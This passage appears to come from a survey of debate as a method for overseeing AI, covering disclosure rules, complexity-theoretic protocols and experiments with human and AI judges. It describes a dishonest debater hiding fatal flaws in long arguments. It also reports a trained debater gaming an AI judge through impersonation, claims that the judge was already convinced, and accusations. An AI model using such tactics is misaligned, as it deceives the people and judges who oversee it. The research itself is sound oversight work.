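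People often do take selection into account. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) studied why a weak argument for a claim can make listeners less inclined to believe it. They propose that listeners expect a persuader to present the strongest evidence available, so weak evidence suggests there is nothing better. In their experiment, a model of a listener who reasons this way fitted people's judgments better than the alternatives.

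AI judges may be less reliable here. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studies language models that give one-sided verdicts on mixed evidence even though their instructions let them decline to take a side. When the models had to list the evidence for and against a claim before ruling, they had usually listed the counterevidence they then overruled.

A designer who can't change how the judge weighs evidence may still be able to control how much space each piece of evidence gets. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, consider a judge who averages the numbers that two opposed advocates disclose. Suppose each advocate has a large pool of observations, of which one fifth are 9s and the rest are 4s, so the true average is 5. One advocate shows only 9s and the other only 4s. If they fill equal amounts of space, the judge arrives at 6.5. Cao and Sun would assign every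 observation its own slot in advance and leave the slot empty if the advocate withholds it. The first advocate then fills one fifth of their slots and the second fills four fifths, so the judge's average is 5. This requires the designer to know what evidence exists before anyone decides what to show, and to stop advocates from using empty slots for their favourite items.

### Rules for larger debates

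Heckett and Conitzer's paper deals with debates that have far more possible arguments. In their main example, a politician wants to know whether minimum wage increases have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 past cases, 32 support one side and 8 support the other, but the politician doesn't know which side has the 32. Two economists, one on each side, know all the cases. Each submits four, and the politician checks all eight. Anyone who submits a case that doesn't support their side loses.

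Both economists can find four cases, so the politician learns nothing from seeing four. Heckett and Conitzer get around this by giving some choices of evidence more weight than others, for reasons unrelated to the question. For example, the politician could announce a preference for countries with seven-letter names. The economist with 32 cases to choose from is more likely to have ones that fit this preference.

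In a more systematic version, the judge announces a random ranking of all possible sets of four cases for each economist and rules for whoever submits the higher-ranked set. An economist with 32 cases can form 35,960 different sets of four, while one with 8 cases can form only 70. The economist with 8 cases therefore wins with probability 70/36,030, or about 0.2%. (This figure follows from Heckett and Conitzer's general bound, which is the wrong side's share of all the available arguments, though they don't give it themselves.) Asking for sets matters because ranking single cases would raise the error to 8/40, or 20%.

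This works even if the economists don't know each other's evidence. If they do, another method has an even lower error. The politician highlights about 0.45% of the sets for each economist at random and announces that a highlighted set beats an unhighlighted one. The politician also tosses a coin in advance for each pair of highlighted sets to decide which one wins. The economist with more evidence can choose from about 162 highlighted sets on average, and the other from about 0.3. The economist with more evidence can therefore nearly always find a set that beats anything the other can submit, and the error falls below 0.0035%.

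In general, the error under a random ranking shrinks roughly in proportion to the wrong side's share of the arguments. Heckett and Conitzer show that when debaters can't see each other's options, in some cases no rule improves on this by more than a constant factor. When debaters can see them, highlighting makes the error fall faster than any fixed power of the ratio of the two sides' argument counts.

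Both methods depend on the right side having many more arguments than the wrong side. In the five-aspect problem, the split is often three to two. A random ranking with one argument from each side would lead to 10 mistakes on average, compared with 5 under the best rule for simultaneous arguments.

Finding the best rule for a particular problem is much harder. A computer can quickly calculate the error of any proposed rule from a full description of the possible states and arguments. But deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Heckett and Conitzer prove NP-completeness by turning a standard logic puzzle, in which the task is to satisfy a list of conditions all at once, into a debate that has an error-free rule only if the puzzle has a solution.

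They also show that random verdicts can help when there are two debaters. In one of their examples, a rule that sometimes tosses a coin gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time, while any rule without coin tosses is wrong at least 5.6% of the time. Glazer and Rubinstein found that random verdicts never help when a single speaker chooses the evidence.

### What a designer can use

The order of speaking is the easiest thing to change, but speaking in turn isn't always better than speaking simultaneously. *Sequential versus simultaneous debates* (Blanchenay, 2010) describes a model by Gilat Levy and Ronny Razin in which two debaters compete for two slots of the judge's attention. One debater's proposal takes one slot to explain, and the other's takes both. The simpler proposal always wins if the debaters compete for one slot at a time, and three quarters of the time if they compete for both at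 once. Neither proposal is right or wrong in this model, so the advantage comes from simplicity alone.

Kovařík and Carey suggest testing a debate by swapping the order of the speakers. If the swap makes a big difference to who wins, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. In one of their examples, the judge becomes very confident after each new piece of evidence and then changes sides at the next one, so the last speaker always wins. A developer can run this test without knowing the right answers.

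It is less clear how much a developer can gain by writing detailed rules for replies. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) is about training models on feedback from other AI systems. Its instructions to the judge mostly describe the goal: Alice should win if her original answer is correct, and the judge should ignore persuasive language. But one rule concerns evidence. If Alice relies on an advanced result from elsewhere without proving it, the judge must count her solution as incorrect, since she may have made the result up. This rule requires hard evidence for a claim that would otherwise be cheap talk.

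A developer could go further and have a program apply an arbitrary table or ranking. The program could follow a rule that looks strange to people as easily as any other. But the debaters would have to learn the rule, and Heckett and Conitzer leave open when debaters can respond well to one too large to write out.

The bigger obstacle is the information such rules require. Glazer and Rubinstein's table is optimal for five independent aspects of equal weight, and there is no reason to expect it to work if one aspect matters more than the other four together. Heckett and Conitzer's methods need the right side to have more arguments, but a single counterexample can refute a long list of supporting examples. An AI debater might also split one finding into ten, and a ranking would reward it for having more to choose from. If an AI debater could invent evidence that passed the politician's checks,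 the economist with 8 real cases would have as many sets to choose from as the one with 32, and the ranking would be no better than a coin toss.

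## Debate protocols when computation is limited

The rules for replies in Glazer and Rubinstein's 2001 paper deal with a handful of facts that a debater can show at once. Irving and colleagues' 2018 paper considers much larger questions. It includes a theorem that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom the right answer wins a debate of polynomial length, provided both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the question, however long the computation takes. As far as anyone knows, a polynomial-time judge working alone can solve only a small part of this class.

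### How a debate narrows to one check

One example is counting primes. A computer can quickly test whether a single number is prime, but there are 2ⁿ numbers of up to n bits, far too many to test one by one. The judge therefore asks Alice for the total and for the count in each half of the range. If the total is false, at least one of the half counts must also be false, and Bob identifies a false one. Alice then splits that half in the same way.

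Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are really six:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 14 is not prime, 15 is |

The judge tests whether 15 is prime, finds that it isn't, and rules for Bob. Apart from this test, the judge only has to check Alice's additions. Doubling the range adds one round. If Alice's total is right, she can answer truthfully in every round, and Bob can't win.

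The judge doesn't need to read much of the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if a circuit with s logic gates can compute the answer, reading log(s) + 3 bits is enough. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits.

Glazer and Rubinstein aimed instead to make as few mistakes as possible with a fixed amount of evidence. The 2018 theorem lets the debate grow with the question, requires no prior probabilities and leaves no mistakes. This is possible because Alice can make many unproved claims and Bob picks one to be checked. Bob has to know which claim is false, as debater 2 does in the game where debater 2 disproves one of three claims. Here, that means knowing how many primes there are in each half.

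### Flaws that neither debater can find

The theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows where an error is. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happened when people with ordinary limits debated physics questions before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

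Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody has factored it. A quick test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater claims that it is, and supports this by claiming that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these sub-claims is false, but anyone who could reliably say which could also factor the number. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help. Spot checks by the judge don't help much either, because almost every small claim in the false argument is true. The honest debater can insist that the argument has a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long and correct argument.

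Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge, who could see that finding factors is much harder than following the proof that the quick test works. Honest and dishonest arguments about physics were harder to tell apart. In their recipe, a dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. The debater ends up with either something true to defend or many false claims to build on. Honest arguments could also be long and fragile. In the examples Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single small claim for the honest side to win.

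Limited computation breaks the economic models' assumption that an informed debater can make any statement that the true state allows. A factor of RSA-2048 exists and would be perfect hard evidence, but the honest debater can't produce it. The judge also learns less from what a debater leaves out than in the five-aspect debate, because a debater who doesn't point out a flaw may have been unable to find it.

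### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) avoids the problem by making the first debater write out every step. A known procedure must be able to answer the question in T steps. Some steps are calculations, and others call for human judgment, such as deciding whether a study has a clear flaw. The model represents human judgment as an oracle that answers single questions and whose workings the protocol can't use. The debaters predict the oracle's answers, while the judge asks actual people. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that formal analyses of this kind treat human answers as correct by definition.

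The protocol has three steps.

1. Alice carries out the whole procedure and writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier results that it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks that step. If it is right, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob does.

Bob can carry out the same procedure himself and look for the first place where his results differ from Alice's, so he no longer has to search for a hidden flaw. If Alice has drafted a contract, for example, the judge needs to read only a few sentences of it, however long it is.

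Competition between debaters is essential when the computation includes calls to a black box such as human judgment. A weak verifier can also settle any PSPACE problem by questioning a single powerful prover, but only if the verifier can use the code of the computation, which is not available for a black box.

People often disagree, so a second version of the protocol treats each human answer as random, as if it came from a person picked from a crowd. At each step, Alice states how likely each answer is. The debaters then draw an answer by adding random numbers they choose independently, so neither can control the result. Bob may stop at any step and dispute Alice's estimate. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out a study because she estimates that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters, and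 Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

Small errors can add up over many steps, so this version needs a limit on how sensitive the procedure is to them. If each human probability is off by at most ε, the probability of a final "yes" must change by less than Kε, for some number K. K is small when the procedure takes an average over a population, and very large when it checks whether an odd number of people would say yes.

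The paper gives the following bounds, where O(·) means "at most a constant times" and ℓ is the length of a question to the oracle:

| | Fixed human answers | Random human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater's time | O(T log T) | O(K²T log T) |
| Judge's time | O(ℓ log T) | O(K² + ℓ log T) |
| Questions put to people | O(1) | O(K²) |
| Chance that the honest debater wins | 1 | at least 3/5 |

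The honest debater needs little more time than it takes to solve the problem, and these bounds hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The protocol is called "doubly-efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge are efficient. But the constants can be large. With K = 1, the protocol as written requires the judge to collect about 20 million human answers to settle one dispute, although a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

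The length of the transcript is a bigger problem. A debater who has written a large piece of software must document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. In the 2018 game, the debaters avoided this by going into detail only where they disagreed.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to avoid both obfuscation and the full transcript. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one to pursue and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She gains if Bob's later estimates, or the human judge in the last round, prove her right. If she has hidden one false sub-claim among q and neither debater knows where it is, Bob can give each a 1/q chance of being false, and Alice can't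 show that he is far off. But an honest Alice needs a "stable" argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in these probabilities. The guarantee holds on average over questions, not for each one, and Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

### Checking a sub-claim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob either objects that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks one of her sub-claims at random. He doesn't need to estimate anything.

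Suppose Alice says that most of the 60 published papers on a question support some statistical assumption, and lists 40 that supposedly do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 30 papers support it, so at least 10 of the 40 on her list don't belong there. If Bob picks one of the 40 at random, he has at least a 1/4 chance of catching her, even if he doesn't know which entries are false.

Now suppose there are 99 papers and Alice lists 50. A single false entry would overturn her majority, and a random pick might catch it only one time in 50. Bob may then object that the claim is too sensitive, and Alice loses.

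Fractional block sensitivity extends this idea from majorities to any agreed rule for combining sub-claims. Call a set of Alice's answers a sensitive block if reversing all of them would change her conclusion. Give each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that makes this possible:

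minimise Σ tᵢ, subject to Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over each sensitive block.

For Alice's list of 40 papers out of 60, every sensitive block contains at least 10 of the 40, so a weight of 1/10 on each listed paper is enough, for a total of 4. For a list of 50 papers out of 99, each listed paper is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the total is 50.

Bob also uses the weights to choose a sub-claim, picking each with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her false answers would change it, so those answers form a sensitive block with a weight of at least 1. Bob therefore picks one of them with a probability of at least 1 divided by the total weight of all sub-claims.

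The full protocol sets a limit ρ on the sensitivity and repeats this at d levels. At each level, Alice breaks down the sub-claim that Bob picked, and Bob checks the sensitivity and picks again. A human judges the claim at the bottom. A false claim at the top loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. Since an honest Alice with a suitable argument always wins, the protocol can repeat the debate and reject her claim if she loses even once. With 60 sub-claims at each of three levels, there are 216,000 claims at the bottom, but if ρ is 4, about 300 runs are enough to catch a false claim 99% of the time.

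In general, the number of runs grows roughly in proportion to ρᵈ, and Li and colleagues prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the questions at the bottom are all different, a checker who errs with probability at most ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ answers from the oracle. This holds even if Bob is honest, cooperates fully with the judge and can see the whole tree of sub-claims. The bound counts the answers that Bob predicts for himself, so it is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge needs only one answer but the debaters have to work through the whole tree. Doing better would require knowing something about how the oracle arrives at its answers, and human judgment has no readable code.

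The random check closely resembles the one in Glazer and Rubinstein's 2004 model. In their three-aspect example, a false claim about either of the two aspects the speaker names could overturn the majority. The fractional block sensitivity is therefore 2, which matches the judge's one-in-two chance of catching a speaker with only one good aspect.

The 2004 judge has only that one check and accepts the mistakes that remain, whereas Li and colleagues can make the risk of accepting a false claim as small as they like by adding runs. The two models also differ on close calls. In Li and colleagues' protocol, an Alice who truthfully lists 50 of 99 papers loses unless she can find a less sensitive argument. Glazer and Rubinstein would count this as a mistake, but Li and colleagues think it reasonable to distrust an argument that requires 50 uncertain human judgments to all be right.

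### Judges and debaters in experiments

These guarantees assume that the check at the end is correct, and repetition makes this assumption harder to satisfy. If the human judge is wrong 1% of the time at random, an honest Alice has about a 95% chance of losing at least one of 300 runs. Counting how often she loses, instead of rejecting her after one loss, would help with random errors, but not if Alice could steer the debate towards questions that people consistently get wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2024) leave open whether debate can work with an oracle that is wrong about some questions.

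Carro and colleagues' *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* offers evidence on how reliable judges are. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological topics such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The experiments included 507 decisions by people recruited online, about half of whom started with a false belief about the general topic.

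Among people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when groups of judges voted after a debate and the votes of more confident judges counted for more.

The results for weaker AI judges were mixed. The following figures are for models that Carro and colleagues had not given a belief about the topic:

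| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. When the prompt gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false belief, its accuracy was 13.1% before the debate and 8.1% after it.

This experiment bears only indirectly on the assumption of correct checks. The judges assessed whole debates, whereas in the protocols a judge checks one small step, which should be easier. Still, 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from a coin toss, and the table shows that whether debate helps or harms can depend on the choice of AI judge.

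Another assumption is that the judge follows the rule as announced. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* challenges this assumption by training debaters against an AI judge whose instructions include ignoring persuasive language. In one experiment, the judge was too weak to solve the mathematics problems itself. When Alice alone addressed this judge, she learned to impersonate others and to write that the judge was already convinced. When Bob could criticise her solution and she could respond, she turned to bold type, capital letters and accusations against Bob. She would have no reason to use these tactics if the judge applied its instructions perfectly. The exchange of arguments still helped, as the weak judge with a rebuttal from Alice was nearly as accurate as the standard judge without one.

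Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested whether training leads to optimal play. They trained two copies of a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, as prover and estimator on multiple-choice questions about long passages. Larger commercial models stood in for the human judge and decided by majority vote whether the final sub-claims were true. Training lasted up to 100 rounds, and the estimator learned from every batch of debates while the prover learned from every fifth batch.

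The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 0.6. The prover barely changed from its starting model, and its average reward was mostly negative. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the sub-claims drifted away from the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 even though it had access to the passage.

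Guan and Hou conclude that the failures are structural and don't result from scale. Their experiment can't establish that, since every model was small and the debates were shallow. They also found that the rewards were only weakly related to correctness, so the debaters may have had little to learn from. The experiment didn't include arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. It does show that training isn't guaranteed to reach a good equilibrium, even when one exists in theory.

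The protocol of Li and colleagues may be easier in this respect, because Bob only has to solve a linear program and make a random draw, which ordinary software could do without training. Alice would still have to learn to divide a claim into sub-claims that support it, and the small models in Guan and Hou's experiment often failed to do that.
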